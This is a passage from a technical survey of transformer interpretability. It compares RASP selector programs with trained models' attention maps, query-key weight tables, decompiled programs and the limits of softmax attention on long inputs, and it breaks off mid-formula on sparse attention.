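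Without BOS, an average over matching tokens alone does not reveal how many there are. Experiments by Behrens and colleagues suggest that a single head might instead mix all the tokens together, and the feed-forward network might then use a separate hidden unit to measure each token's share of the mixture. Behrens and colleagues call this inventory-based counting, and they call the RASP program's method, which compares pairs of tokens, relation-based counting. Their softmax models without BOS came close to perfect accuracy only when the embedding and the feed-forward hidden layer both had more dimensions than the alphabet had tokens, which is enough for inventory-based counting. The models trained by Weiss and colleagues had 512 hidden units for 26 tokens, more than enough for this method, but because their inputs varied in length, they would also have had to convert shares into counts.

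### Sorting without comparing tokens

Sorting is the one task where removing a layer made almost no difference. In the first layer of its RASP program, each letter attends to § and to every letter that should come before it, with ties broken by position, and uses the weight on § to count those letters. In "§cba", two letters are smaller than "c", one is smaller than "b" and none are smaller than "a", so their places in the output are 3, 2 and 1. In the second layer, each position selects the letter whose place equals its own position, which produces "§abc".

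The second step needs the result of the first, so a one-layer model can't run this program. One-layer models nevertheless averaged 99.0%, and with two heads they reached 99.9%, marginally better than the two-layer models. Weiss and colleagues found that the one-layer models' attention map was relatively uniform. They inferred that the limited alphabet had let the models carry out a bucket sort, which counts how often each possible token occurs and writes the tokens out in order.

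On "§cba", uniform attention gives each of the four tokens a weight of 1/4. Since § occurs exactly once, its weight implies that the input has four positions, so each letter also occurs once. The feed-forward network at position 2 then has to output the second letter in alphabetical order, given one "a", one "b" and one "c". This procedure never compares one token with another, so neither selector in the RASP program has a counterpart in it.

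The two methods should perform differently as the alphabet grows. The RASP program works for an alphabet of any size, but a bucket sort needs the feed-forward network to keep track of every possible token. Weiss and colleagues used 100 tokens and 512 hidden units, which is more than enough for a bucket sort. Training one-layer models with a much larger alphabet, or a much smaller hidden layer, would show whether they depend on bucket sort.

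Removing the feed-forward network leads to yet another solution. In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer, attention-only model to sort lists of numbers. In one of the two main arrangements they found, each head handled a different part of the vocabulary.

### Training a model towards the predicted maps

The mismatches raise the question of whether a real transformer could run the more complicated programs at all. Weiss and colleagues tested this with attention supervision, which rewards a model during training for having the predicted maps as well as for giving the right answers. The training loss becomes

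$$L = L_{\text{output}} + 100\cdot\frac{1}{N}\sum_{h,i,j}\left(a^{(h)}_{ij}-P^{(h)}_{ij}\right)^2$$

where $L_{\text{output}}$ is the usual loss on the answers, $h$ runs over the supervised heads, $a^{(h)}$ and $P^{(h)}$ are the learned and predicted maps, and $N$ is the number of entries in the sum. The factor of 100 makes up for how small the mean squared error is.

They applied this to double counting, sorting and "most frequent", all with a BOS token, and trained one model per task for 250 epochs instead of the usual 100. Accuracy was 99.9% for double counting and "most frequent" and 99.0% for sorting. For all three tasks, the learned maps looked similar to the predicted ones.

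This shows that a transformer of the predicted size can solve the task by running the program. It does not show that ordinary training would produce the program, and the earlier results indicate that it usually doesn't, since models trained on answers alone did not have the predicted maps for any of these three tasks. A close match to the predicted maps is also much less surprising when the training loss penalizes every departure from them. Anyone who cites such a heatmap as evidence about a trained model should therefore say whether the model had attention supervision. Huang and colleagues avoided the issue in 2026 by extracting programs from models that had already finished training.

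The accuracies may indicate when a program is hard to learn. For "most frequent", the best model without supervision reached only 95.99%, so training on the predicted maps may have led to a better solution, although the extra epochs could account for some of the gain. Supervision didn't help with sorting. The supervised model scored slightly lower than the best unsupervised one, even though its alphabet had 52 letters instead of 100, probably because bucket sort was the easier solution to learn.

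Even these heatmaps leave parts of the programs untested. The sorting model's maps are for the input "§fedcbaABCDEF", in which no character occurs twice, so the rule for breaking ties never applies. Every layer of the "most frequent" model has two heads, but the program needs only one in each of the last two layers. Weiss and colleagues supervised and displayed only one head in each of those layers, so the other could contribute in ways the program does not describe.

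### Reversal at unfamiliar lengths

In all these experiments, the test inputs had the same range of lengths as the training inputs. The RASP program for reversal works at every length, so a model that implements it should also reverse inputs outside that range. Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability* with three operations on strings of "a" and "b": copying, reversing, and swapping each letter for the other. (They call the swap "flip", which is unrelated to the `flip` selector.) They trained small models on strings of 21 to 30 or 31 to 40 letters and then varied the length of the test strings.

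The models failed at copying, swapping and reversal as soon as strings were longer than any in training. Most errors in copying and swapping came from stopping too early, and the letters that the models did produce were usually right. In reversal, even the beginning of the output was wrong. On strings shorter than those in training, models trained on copying alone or swapping alone made few errors or none, but the models never learned to reverse these shorter strings.

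Zavoral and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in the attention maps each task requires. Copying always takes the first output letter from position 0, but reversing takes it from the last position, which is 34 in a 35-letter string and 24 in a 25-letter string. A model trained on a narrow range of lengths could learn the right map for each length without learning the rule that connects them. On those lengths, its maps would match `flip` as well as those of a model that had learned the rule. The researchers measured output errors and did not compare maps, so whether this happened in their models is unknown.

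Their models had one layer and one head, and they reversed strings of familiar lengths almost perfectly. This can still be consistent with the finding that reversal needs two layers, because these were sequence-to-sequence models, in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the output one token at a time. Even with one layer, such a model has two successive attention steps, first within the encoder and then from the decoder to the encoder. The first step could compute the string's length for the second to use.

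The two-letter alphabet may have made reversal harder to generalize. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* reports that transformers generalized well to longer inputs when counting, sorting and copying strings without repeated tokens, but not when copying strings with repeated tokens. If no token repeats, a model can copy with an induction head and doesn't have to keep track of positions. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) shows theoretically that when tokens can repeat, reversal cannot be expressed in C-RASP[pos], a variant of RASP that restricts how programs can use positions. Ordinary RASP can express reversal in two lines because a program can calculate `length - indices - 1` and select the position with that number.

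## Reading the selection rule from query and key weights

An attention map records where a head attended on one input, while a selector's condition applies to every possible pair of query and key values. A vocabulary of 150 numbers has 22,500 such pairs, but the map for a ten-token input under a causal mask has only 55 entries. The weights in a map also depend on one another, so a key may get little attention either because the head doesn't select for it or because another key in the same row scored higher.

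Query and key weights avoid both problems. They are the same for every input, and they determine the attention score of any pair before softmax normalizes the scores across keys. A researcher can therefore compute the score for two tokens that never occur together in the test data. The calculation is simplest in the first layer, where the residual stream contains only token and position embeddings.

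### Four tables

Models built like GPT-2 represent each position by the sum of two learned vectors, one for the token and one for the position number. If position $i$ holds token $t_i$, the first layer receives

$$x_i=e_{t_i}+p_i$$

Substituting this into the formula for the attention score and multiplying out gives four terms, apart from the constant factor $1/\sqrt d$:

$$x_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,x_j=e_{t_i}^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_{t_j}+e_{t_i}^{\top}W_{QK}\,p_j+p_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_{t_j}+p_i^{\top}W_{QK}\,p_j$$

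Each term depends on one property of the query and one property of the key, so a table can list all its values. If the columns of $E$ are the token vectors and the columns of $P$ are the position vectors, the four tables are:

| Table | Rows (query) | Columns (key) | A rule it could hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| $E^{\top}W_{QK}E$ | token | token | attend to copies of the current token |
| $E^{\top}W_{QK}P$ | token | position | from a separator, attend to position 0 |
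| $P^{\top}W_{QK}E$ | position | token | from position 5, attend to commas |
| $P^{\top}W_{QK}P$ | position | position | attend to the previous position |

Huang and colleagues translate every first-layer head into these four selectors, with learned numbers in place of truth values. Some rules are easy to recognize. For "key equals query", the token-token table has high scores on its main diagonal:

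| | key a | key b | key c |
|---|---|---|---|
| **query a** | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| **query b** | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| **query c** | 0 | 0 | 10 |

For "key is at query minus one", the high scores in the position-position table are one place to the left of the diagonal:

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **query 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 1** | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **query 2** | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
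| **query 3** | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A single table need not contain the whole rule, because softmax acts on the sum of all four. Suppose the tokens are numbers and each number states how many positions to go back, as in `select(indices, indices - tokens, ==)`. A head can follow this rule if its position-position table contains $2ij-j^2$ and its token-position table contains $-2tj$, where $t$ is the number at the query position. Here are the scores for position 5 when it holds the number 2:

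| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 | key 4 | key 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **position-position** | 0 | 9 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 25 |
| **token-position** | 0 | −4 | −8 | −12 | −16 | −20 |
| **sum** | 0 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 5 |

The sum is highest at position 3, two places back. Someone who read only the position-position table would conclude that every position attends to itself.

### What the weights leave undetermined

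Different weights can produce exactly the same attention maps, so some of their features mean nothing on their own. The score depends on the query weights $W_Q$ and the key weights $W_K$ only through the product $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$. For any invertible matrix $A$, replacing $W_Q$ with $AW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $(A^{-1})^{\top}W_K$ leaves this product unchanged:

$$(AW_Q)^{\top}(A^{-1})^{\top}W_K=W_Q^{\top}A^{\top}(A^{-1})^{\top}W_K=W_Q^{\top}W_K$$

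Two heads can therefore apply the same selector even if their query weights look unrelated. Comparing the products avoids this problem.

Softmax is the source of another ambiguity. If a number $c_i$ that depends only on the query is added to every score in a row, it cancels:

$$\frac{\exp(s_{ij}+c_i)}{\sum_m\exp(s_{im}+c_i)}=\frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_m\exp(s_{im})}$$

Only differences within a row affect attention, so a row of scores (5, 5, 15) gives the same attention as (−10, −10, 0). The sign of a score therefore does not show whether a head gives a key high or low attention. It helps to subtract each row's mean before reading the table.

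Adding a number to a column changes the attention because it raises one key's score for every query. However, the weights do not determine which table such a preference belongs to. If we add a vector $v$ to every token vector and subtract it from every position vector, each sum $x_i$ and every score stay the same. But the quantity $v^{\top}W_{QK}\,e_{t_j}$, which favours some key tokens over others whatever the query, moves from the position-token table to the token-token table. We can collect these preferences more cleanly in a separate term that depends only on the key, and the dialect of Huang and colleagues has selectors for this purpose.

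In a model with a causal mask, no position can attend to a later one. The entries above the main diagonal of the position-position table therefore have no effect, and large values there are not evidence of a rule.

### Deeper layers

After the first layer, the residual stream also contains whatever earlier heads and feed-forward networks have added. It is still a sum, so the scores still split into terms, one for each pair of contributions. Take the two-layer string-copying model from the first section. Its first head collects the preceding token at each position, and its second head compares the current token with these collected tokens. The table for this comparison is

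$$E^{\top}\,W_{QK}^{(2)}\,W_{OV}^{(1)}\,E$$

where the numbers in brackets are layers. Its rows are current tokens and its columns are tokens that the first head has collected, so "key equals query" again appears as a diagonal. The value-output matrix of the first head enters the formula because it determines how that head writes a token into the residual stream.

The number of tables grows quickly with depth. One model, which finds the most frequent character, has four layers of four heads. Its translation starts with two variables, the token and the position. In each layer, every head collects every existing variable, which multiplies the number of variables by five, and splitting the feed-forward network into one part per input doubles it again. The four layers therefore receive 2, 20, 200 and 2,000 variables. Each head in the last layer needs a selector for every pair of its 2,000 variables,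 which makes 16 million selectors across the four heads. These selectors account for nearly all of the 16,201,616 lines that Huang and colleagues reduced to three.

Layer normalization makes the split inexact. Before a head reads a vector, GPT-2 divides it by the standard deviation of its entries, which depends on the token and the position together. The translation is exact only if a constant can replace this standard deviation. Huang and colleagues learn such constants for each trained model and check whether the altered model still gives the same answers. They cite earlier work that fine-tuned language models to work without the division, with little loss in performance, but a model without such training may depend on it.

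### From millions of selectors to a few named rules

Huang and colleagues find the selectors that matter by pruning in three rounds, which avoids writing out the full program. They first remove connections between whole components, then individual paths through the network, and finally single query-key tables. Each item has a gate, and training adjusts the gates to remove as many items as possible while keeping the model's output probabilities close to the original. In the first two rounds, a learned constant replaces each removed item.

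The last round uses the fact that softmax cancels any term that is the same for every key. A table's term therefore drops out if its key side becomes constant, but if the query side becomes constant, a preference among keys remains, and the program records it as a key-only selector.

The researchers measure success by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which the program and the model make the same prediction at every position that counted in training. They accept programs that reach 90% and choose the shortest.

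They then try to replace each remaining matrix with a named rule from a small library that includes "key equals query", "key is at query minus one", "every third position", "attend to BOS" and "no preference". They try the rules in a fixed order and keep the first one that preserves at least 95% of the pruned model's match accuracy. A name in the final program therefore shows that the rule reproduces most of the model's answers, but not how closely the original matrix resembled the rule. They also multiply the library's scores by 10,000, so attention under a named rule is practically all-or-nothing even if the trained head's was not.

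Only 34% of the selectors in the published programs have a name from the library. The others remain matrices, which Huang and colleagues simplify by pushing their entries towards zero and then towards whole numbers. Average match accuracy stayed at 95% after the replacements. Two models fell below the 90% threshold, to 86% on a counting task and 80% on a task with three interleaved majority votes.

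### Copying and sorting

Both selectors in the string-copying program received names. The first became "key is at query minus one", and the second, which compares the current token with the collected ones, became "key equals query". For special tokens such as the separator, the second selector has a different rule, which looks for a position preceded by BOS. Suppose the input is BOS, 1, 3, 4, 2 and a separator, after which the model has to write the string again:

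| Current token | Preceding token to look for | Token found there | Model writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| separator | BOS | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | separator | end marker |

In the last row, the token after 2 is the separator. The program's output step favors no token in this case, so a constant bias towards the end marker determines the output.

Position 0 can attend only to itself, so the preceding token it collects is also BOS. The program therefore predicts that the separator will split its attention equally between BOS and the 1. The half on BOS does not change the answer, but if the predicted map omits it, the comparison will count it as an error.

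The sorting model has one layer with one head, and its program has one selector, a token-token table that matches nothing in the library. In each row, the scores are highest for keys slightly larger than the query and fall as the keys get larger. Keys no larger than the query all have similar, low scores. Given 10, 15, 4, 9 and a separator, the model writes 4 first because small keys have the highest scores in the separator's row. The head then attends mostly to 9 when the query is 4, to 10 when it is 9, and to 15 when it is 10. When the query is 15, no number is larger, so attention spreads out, and the feed-forward network converts this into the end marker.

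A true-or-false selector cannot express "the smallest key larger than the query", because its value for each pair depends only on the query and that key. When the query is 4, the head should attend to 10 if the input has no 9, but not if it does. A table of scores can express this rule by ranking 9 above 10 and 10 above 15, since softmax favours the highest-ranked key present. Someone who compared this head's attention maps only with ordinary selectors would find "key is larger than query" the nearest match and would mispredict how the head divides its attention.

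This algorithm also differs from the two that came up for sorting in the experiments by Weiss and colleagues. Their program counts how many tokens are smaller, and a bucket sort tallies the whole vocabulary. The algorithm here depends on the model writing one number at a time, so that the current token is the last number written. It also depends on the numbers being distinct, because a head that always moved on to a larger number would skip the second of two 9s.

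A model can use different selectors for the same behaviour at different points in training. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs from a model trained to copy strings in which single tokens may repeat but pairs of neighbouring tokens may not, one from a checkpoint after 3,300 training steps and one from the final model. At the checkpoint, a second-layer head added two selectors. One compared the current token with the token before the key, and the other compared the preceding token with the one two places before the key. Only the right position satisfied both, so it had the highest total. In the final model, the feed-forward network first combined each token and the two before it into a single variable, and one selector compared these combinations. Both versions copied almost perfectly, so the change could not be detected from accuracy.

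### Which models have a readable program

Huang and colleagues trained their models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. In their main comparison, decompilation worked for every algorithmic task and most of the formal languages that models had learned to solve at the longer lengths, but never for models that failed there:

| | Generalized to longer inputs | Decompiled | Did not generalize | Decompiled |
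|---|---|---|---|---|
| algorithmic tasks | 8 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| formal languages | 14 | 9 | 3 | 0 |

The three algorithmic tasks that no model generalized on were binary addition, copying strings with repeated tokens, and deciding whether a string contains an even number of 1s. The formal languages are sets of strings defined by simple rules, such as strings of alternating 1s and 0s, or balanced brackets up to a fixed depth.

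Huang and colleagues tested whether erratic answers on long inputs were all that prevented the other models from being decompiled into simple programs. They took six models that were nearly perfect up to 50 tokens but failed on longer inputs, and required the program to match the model only up to 50 tokens. Decompilation succeeded for three of the six. For the other three, removing the normalization step left almost no agreement with the original model, even on inputs the original handled well.

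The link between decompilation and generalization is strong but not exact. The researchers retrained models with ten random seeds per task. For the interleaved majority votes, two of the ten models could be decompiled, although none reached 90% accuracy on the longest inputs. Conversely, five of the formal languages had models that generalized but needed the original layer normalization. A failed decompilation is therefore weak evidence against a candidate program, since the model might use the program's selectors in a form that the method cannot extract.

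After pruning, ten models trained to find the most frequent character had seven different sets of connections, but all ten gave the same program. A program does not specify which head applies a rule, so models that apply the same rule in different heads count as equivalent even though their wiring diagrams differ.

All these models are small, with at most four layers and vectors of at most 256 numbers, and each learned a single task. Huang and colleagues think it unlikely that a whole language model has a simple RASP program, though parts of one might.

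### Rotary position encodings

The four tables also require a model that adds position vectors to its token vectors. Many current language models, including Llama 3 and Qwen3, use rotary position encodings instead. These split each query and key into two-dimensional components and rotate every component by an angle proportional to its position. In the polar form given by *Decoupling the "What" and "Where" With Polar Coordinate Positional Embeddings* (2025), the score is

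$$s_{ij}\propto\sum_c |q_c|\,|k_c|\cos\!\big((i-j)\,\theta_c+\varphi^{q}_c-\varphi^{k}_c\big)$$

where $\theta_c$ is the angle by which component $c$ turns per position, and $\varphi^q_c$ and $\varphi^k_c$ are the directions of the query and key before rotation. The distance $i-j$ appears inside the same cosine as the directions, which depend on the tokens, so there is no separate position table to read.

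In the first layer, we can instead compute one token-token table for each distance. A "key equals query" selector gives high scores along the diagonal of every table. A "key is at query minus one" selector gives high scores throughout the table for distance 1 and low scores in the others.

Testing a head on inputs can narrow down the possibilities before anyone computes these tables. *Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025) compares a head's attention before and after rearranging the tokens. The head gets a high positional score if the weights stay at the same positions and a high symbolic score if they move with the tokens. Uniform attention scores high on both because rearranging the tokens doesn't change it. Components that rotate quickly tended to behave positionally, and slower ones symbolically. In RASP terms, the scores are evidence of whether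 the selector's keys are `indices` or `tokens`, but not of which condition the selector applies to them.

Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, connected positional and symbolic behaviour to the geometry of queries and keys. They trained a 12-layer model with one head per layer on two tasks. In the number task, numbers give how many positions to go back, as in the worked example above. In the letter task, letters identify an earlier pair that starts with the same letter. The number task produced both positional and symbolic heads, while the letter task produced only symbolic ones.

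For the number task, their construction gives all keys the same direction, so the tokens at the keys have no influence. Each query's direction depends on its number and is chosen so that rotation aligns it with the key at the right distance. With a single component, a query for distance $n$ needs $\varphi^k-\varphi^q=n\theta$. The queries and keys of one trained layer had a similar arrangement when plotted in the component that contributed most to its attention. The evidence to look for in a head of this kind is therefore keys that point in one direction and queries whose directions vary with their numbers.

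The geometry also limits how well the rule extends to longer inputs, because more distances have to share one circle and the score of the right key gets closer to that of the best-scoring wrong key. Urrutia and colleagues prove that in their construction the gap between the two scores is at most $2\pi^2/n^2$ for inputs of length $n$, or about 0.002 at length 100. For the symbolic construction, with eight letters and a slow rotation typical of their trained models, the corresponding limit is about 0.13. Consistent with these limits, the trained models stayed above 90% accuracy on the letter task up to length 850, 53 times the training length, but hardly generalized on the number task.

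The proof covers one head with a single rotating component, while real heads add up many such components. Even so, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answering without step-by-step reasoning, showed the same contrast on one-step versions of the tasks. At length 100, all three scored below 10% on numbers and above 65% on letters. A table computed from the weights for short distances may therefore suggest a positional selector that the head cannot apply over longer distances.

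### Rules between features in GPT-2

Tables of single tokens soon become inadequate in a language model, because heads in later layers respond to properties such as "name of a Canadian city". In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) replaced the tokens in the rows and columns with features learned by sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The score between two features $d_q$ and $d_k$ is $d_q^{\top}W_{QK}\,d_k$, the same calculation as for tokens.

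They applied this to GPT-2 small and looked for pairs of features that explain when a given output feature of a head activates. A typical rule from the first layer is that "if" followed later by "then" activates a certain feature. There are far too many pairs to examine, so for each output feature they took 100 promising key features, paired each with 100 query features, and ranked the resulting 10,000 pairs. About 100 rules of this form were enough to describe most features well, but the fit was worse in higher layers.

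The test was fairly lenient. For each feature, the positive examples were the 100 text passages that activated it most strongly, and the negative examples did not activate it at all. A rule could pass without predicting any of the weaker activations in between.

A positive score between two features is not enough to define a selector, because the head may give a higher score to a third feature, which then takes most of the attention and suppresses the output. Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues call this an absence rule, and they found such rules for over a quarter of the features in the first layer. For example, when "speaks" is the query, a Canadian city might promote "English" unless the city is Montreal. A candidate selector based only on the highest-scoring pair would miss this exception.

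### Models with selectors built in

Another way to get a readable table is to train a model whose tables are always readable. *Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) keeps each variable in its own part of the residual stream and makes each head of the main kind read exactly one variable as its query and one as its key. The query-key matrix is then a table of zeros and ones with a single 1 in each row. The head attends to the nearest matching key, or to BOS if no key matches. Training starts with a probability distribution over such tables and gradually narrows it to a single table, after which the model can be converted directly into a Python program. *Weights to Code* (2026) takes a similar approach with an architecture called the Discrete Transformer.

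In these models, the selector is part of the network, so nobody has to infer it from approximate numbers. However, the architecture is restricted and harder to optimize, and the resulting program describes only the model trained this way.

Exact tables also reveal irregularities. One of the programs that Friedman, Wettig and Chen extracted performs a small induction task on sequences of ten positions. Its first head is supposed to attend to the previous position, and it does so in rows 1 to 8 of its table. Row 0 selects position 7. Nothing comes before position 0, so this is harmless if the rule doesn't use that position. Row 9 selects position 0 instead of position 8. An attention map would show this second exception only if the input reached position 9.

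## Soft attention compared with all-or-nothing selection

The tables computed from query and key weights contain attention scores, and the same scores can produce sharp attention in a short input and diffuse attention in a long one. Softmax gives some weight to every available key, so selected keys lose weight as the number of other keys grows. A selector doesn't depend on length in this way, so a trained head can match one well on short inputs and badly on long ones even though the head's rule stays the same.

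### Soft, unique-hard and average-hard attention

Soft attention is the ordinary kind, with weights computed by softmax. In unique-hard attention, one key with the highest score gets all the weight, and a fixed rule picks the leftmost or the rightmost if several keys tie. In average-hard attention, tied keys share the weight equally. For a row with scores 2, 5, 5 and 1, the weights are:

| | key 0 | key 1 | key 2 | key 3 |
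|---|---|---|---|---|
| **soft** | 0.024 | 0.484 | 0.484 | 0.009 |
| **unique-hard, leftmost** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **unique-hard, rightmost** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **average-hard** | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021) call average-hard attention "saturated attention" in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*. Softmax attention approaches this limit as a network's weights grow, and they cite earlier evidence that heads in several pretrained models come close to it.

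A RASP selector assumes average-hard attention, because all the positions it selects count equally. The definition of attention matters when a program averages or counts, but not when a selector picks one key per row. *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) lists which hand-built constructions work under which definition. Averaging over all positions, for example, works under soft and average-hard attention but not under unique-hard attention. Some variants of RASP make a different assumption. B-RASP, which *Transformers as Transducers* (2024) builds on, allows only truth values and is equivalent to a masked transformer with unique-hard attention. When several positions satisfy a condition, a candidate program in B-RASP predicts that one of them gets all the attention, whereas a program in ordinary RASP predicts equal shares.

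Soft attention approaches average-hard attention only if the ties are exact. Two keys with scores of 5 and 4.9 get 52% and 48% of the weight. If we multiply the scores by 100 to sharpen the attention, the first key gets 99.995%. A head that averages over several keys may therefore look less like its selector after sharpening.

### How far the selected keys must lead

Suppose that a selector picks $k$ of the $n$ available keys and that a head gives each of them a score $g$ higher than every other key. Only differences within a row matter, so we can set the lower score to 0. Each selected key then contributes $e^g$ to the sum in the softmax and each unselected key contributes 1. The selected keys' share of the attention is

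$$w=\frac{k\,e^{g}}{k\,e^{g}+n-k}$$

With one selected key and a lead of 5, $e^g$ is about 148. The key gets 148/(148 + 49) ≈ 0.75 of the attention when there are 50 keys, but only 148/(148 + 499) ≈ 0.23 when there are 500. Solving for the lead gives

$$g=\ln\frac{w}{1-w}+\ln\frac{n-k}{k}$$

For 99% of the weight on a single key, this is $\ln(99(n-1))$:

| Available keys | Weight with a lead of 5 | Lead needed for 99% |
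|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.75 | 8.5 |
| 500 | 0.23 | 10.8 |
| 5,000 | 0.03 | 13.1 |

A near-perfect match at the training length may therefore not hold at longer ones. A head with a lead of 8.5 puts 99% of its attention on the right key among 50, 91% among 500 and 49% among 5,000. The same decline occurs within a single map if the model has a causal mask, because later queries can attend to more keys. Averaging over all rows can hide this decline, but plotting the selected weight against the query's position can reveal it.

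The problem affects selectors that pick one key or a few, such as `flip`, the previous-position selector and the induction rule. Selectors that pick a fixed share of the keys avoid it. If half the keys are selected, $n$ cancels out of the formula, and a lead of 5 gives the selected keys 99.3% of the weight at any length.

A researcher can also use the formula to predict how a match will change with input length. The ratio of two weights in a row depends only on the difference between their scores, so the lead is roughly the logarithm of the ratio of the average selected weight to the average unselected weight. If a head has a lead of 5 at length 50, its selected weight at length 500 should be about 0.23. A much lower value would mean that the scores had changed, as they do in the positional heads that Urrutia and colleagues constructed, where the lead shrinks as inputs get longer.

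### Why attention must disperse

A model could keep its attention sharp if its scores grew with the length of the input. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved that ordinary transformers cannot do this indefinitely. Suppose all scores lie between $m$ and $M$, and call the difference the spread, $\delta=M-m$. The numerator of a softmax weight is at most $e^M$, and each of the $n$ terms in the denominator is at least $e^m$. No key can therefore get a weight above

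$$\frac{e^{M}}{n\,e^{m}}=\frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

which approaches zero as $n$ grows. The remaining step is to show that the scores are bounded. If the input vectors come from a finite set, they lie in a bounded region. Feed-forward networks are continuous, so they map it to another bounded region, and attention only averages vectors that are already in one. Queries and keys therefore stay bounded at every layer, however long the input is.

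How soon this matters depends on the spread. Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in Google's Gemma 2B language model on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. It averaged 5.69 across heads, and the largest was 14.78. Suppose one key had the highest possible score and all others had the lowest. At the end of the file, a head with the average spread could give that key only about 7% of its attention, while the head with the largest spread could give it 99.8%. Many heads in this model therefore could not match a single-key selector at that length, even if they ranked every key correctly.

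They also trained a small model with a single attention head to find the largest item in a set of up to 16 and report one of its features. Accuracy was 98.6% for sets of 16 items, 81.3% for 256, 53.8% for 1,024 and 12.4% for 16,384. In the attention maps, the head's attention became less concentrated on the largest item as the sets grew.

Such a decline can occur because the right key has the highest score but too little weight, or because a wrong key scores higher. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, found both faults on the same task. In ordinary softmax networks, the learned scores contained errors of a few thousandths of the range of values, which made no difference among 16 items but led to wrong choices among thousands. A different network, which compares items in pairs, had learned the right selection, but softmax gave the right candidates too little weight. Its accuracy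 fell to 42% on 4,096 items with soft attention, but was at least 99.96% at every size when the same weights were used at zero temperature, where only the top-scoring candidates count.

Measuring both top-key agreement and selected weight can distinguish these faults. If selected weight falls as inputs get longer but top-key agreement stays high, the selector still describes how the head ranks keys. If both fall, either the selector is wrong for long inputs or the head applies it too imprecisely.

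### When soft attention can simulate hard attention

The dispersion theorem does not apply when its assumptions fail. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) starts from a related result by Hahn. If a soft-attention model has fixed parameters, bounded position embeddings and position-wise operations that can magnify differences only by a limited factor, changing one token in an input of length $n$ changes any activation by at most $O(1/n)$. Under average-hard attention, changing one token can change the output by a fixed amount at any input length. A soft-attention model that matches a hard one must therefore break at least one of Hahn's assumptions.

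Temperature scaling multiplies the scores by a factor that grows with the length of the input. If the lead is constant, a factor proportional to $\log n$ is enough, in line with the formula above. If the lead shrinks as the input gets longer, the factor must grow faster. Yang and colleagues prove that, if the input vectors stay bounded, soft attention can approximate any average-hard transformer using the same parameters when the factor grows like $\frac{1}{\gamma}\log\frac{n}{\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between a top score and the next one at length $n$. For a gap of $1/n$, the factor is of order $n\log n$.

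Position embeddings that grow without limit can keep attention focused at a constant temperature. The head described earlier that goes back a given number of positions is an example. Its scores around the target were 5, 8, **9**, 8, 5, falling off with the square of the distance. The target gets

$$\frac{1}{1+2(e^{-1}+e^{-4}+e^{-9}+\dots)}\approx 0.56$$

of the attention, and adding more distant keys hardly changes the sum. The lead is only 1, which would leave the target with about 0.5% of the weight if 499 other keys all tied for second place. Multiplying the scores by 5.3 raises the target's share to 99% at any length. The price is that the key at position $j$ has to encode $j^2$, which is a million at position 1,000.

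Rounding can remove errors after the attention step. Suppose that the head collects a truth value, coded as 1 or 0. A feed-forward network can turn everything up to 1/4 into 0 and everything from 3/4 upwards into 1:

$$f(x)=2\max(0,\,x-\tfrac14)-2\max(0,\,x-\tfrac34)$$

If the value is 1 at the selected key and 0 elsewhere, the head with a lead of 5 collects 0.752 at length 50. This is rounded to exactly 1, so the nearly one quarter of the attention that goes to the wrong keys has no effect on the answer. The rounded output starts to fall at length 51 and is exactly 0 from length 447, where the result is "false" although the right key still gets the most attention. Rounding more general numbers to the precision that long inputs require takes a feed-forward network that grows with the input.

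Layer normalization is another way around Hahn's result. In its original form, it can magnify small differences without limit, so later layers may still be able to use a signal that attention has diluted.

### Remedies in newer architectures

Several proposals change the attention function itself. Logarithmic scaling multiplies the scores by $s\ln n$, which raises the contribution of a selected key from $e^g$ to $n^{sg}$. Its weight becomes

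$$\frac{n^{sg}}{n^{sg}+n-1}$$

This approaches 1 if $sg > 1$ and 0 if $sg < 1$, so scaling helps only heads whose lead exceeds $1/s$. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes a language model's failure to find the right document in very large collections to dispersion, and tests this scaling with $s$ starting at 0.43. At that starting value, a head would need a lead of at least 2.3.

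Veličković and colleagues instead lowered the temperature for rows with diffuse attention, without retraining the model. This raised accuracy from 53.8% to 57.7% at 1,024 items and from 12.4% to 14.0% at 16,384 items. They call the method ad hoc and note that the theorem still applies to it.

Sparse alternatives to softmax can give keys a weight of exactly zero. Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention*, use a function called α-entmax:

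$$a_i=\big[(\alpha-1)\,s_i-\tau\big]_+^{1/(\alpha-1)}$$

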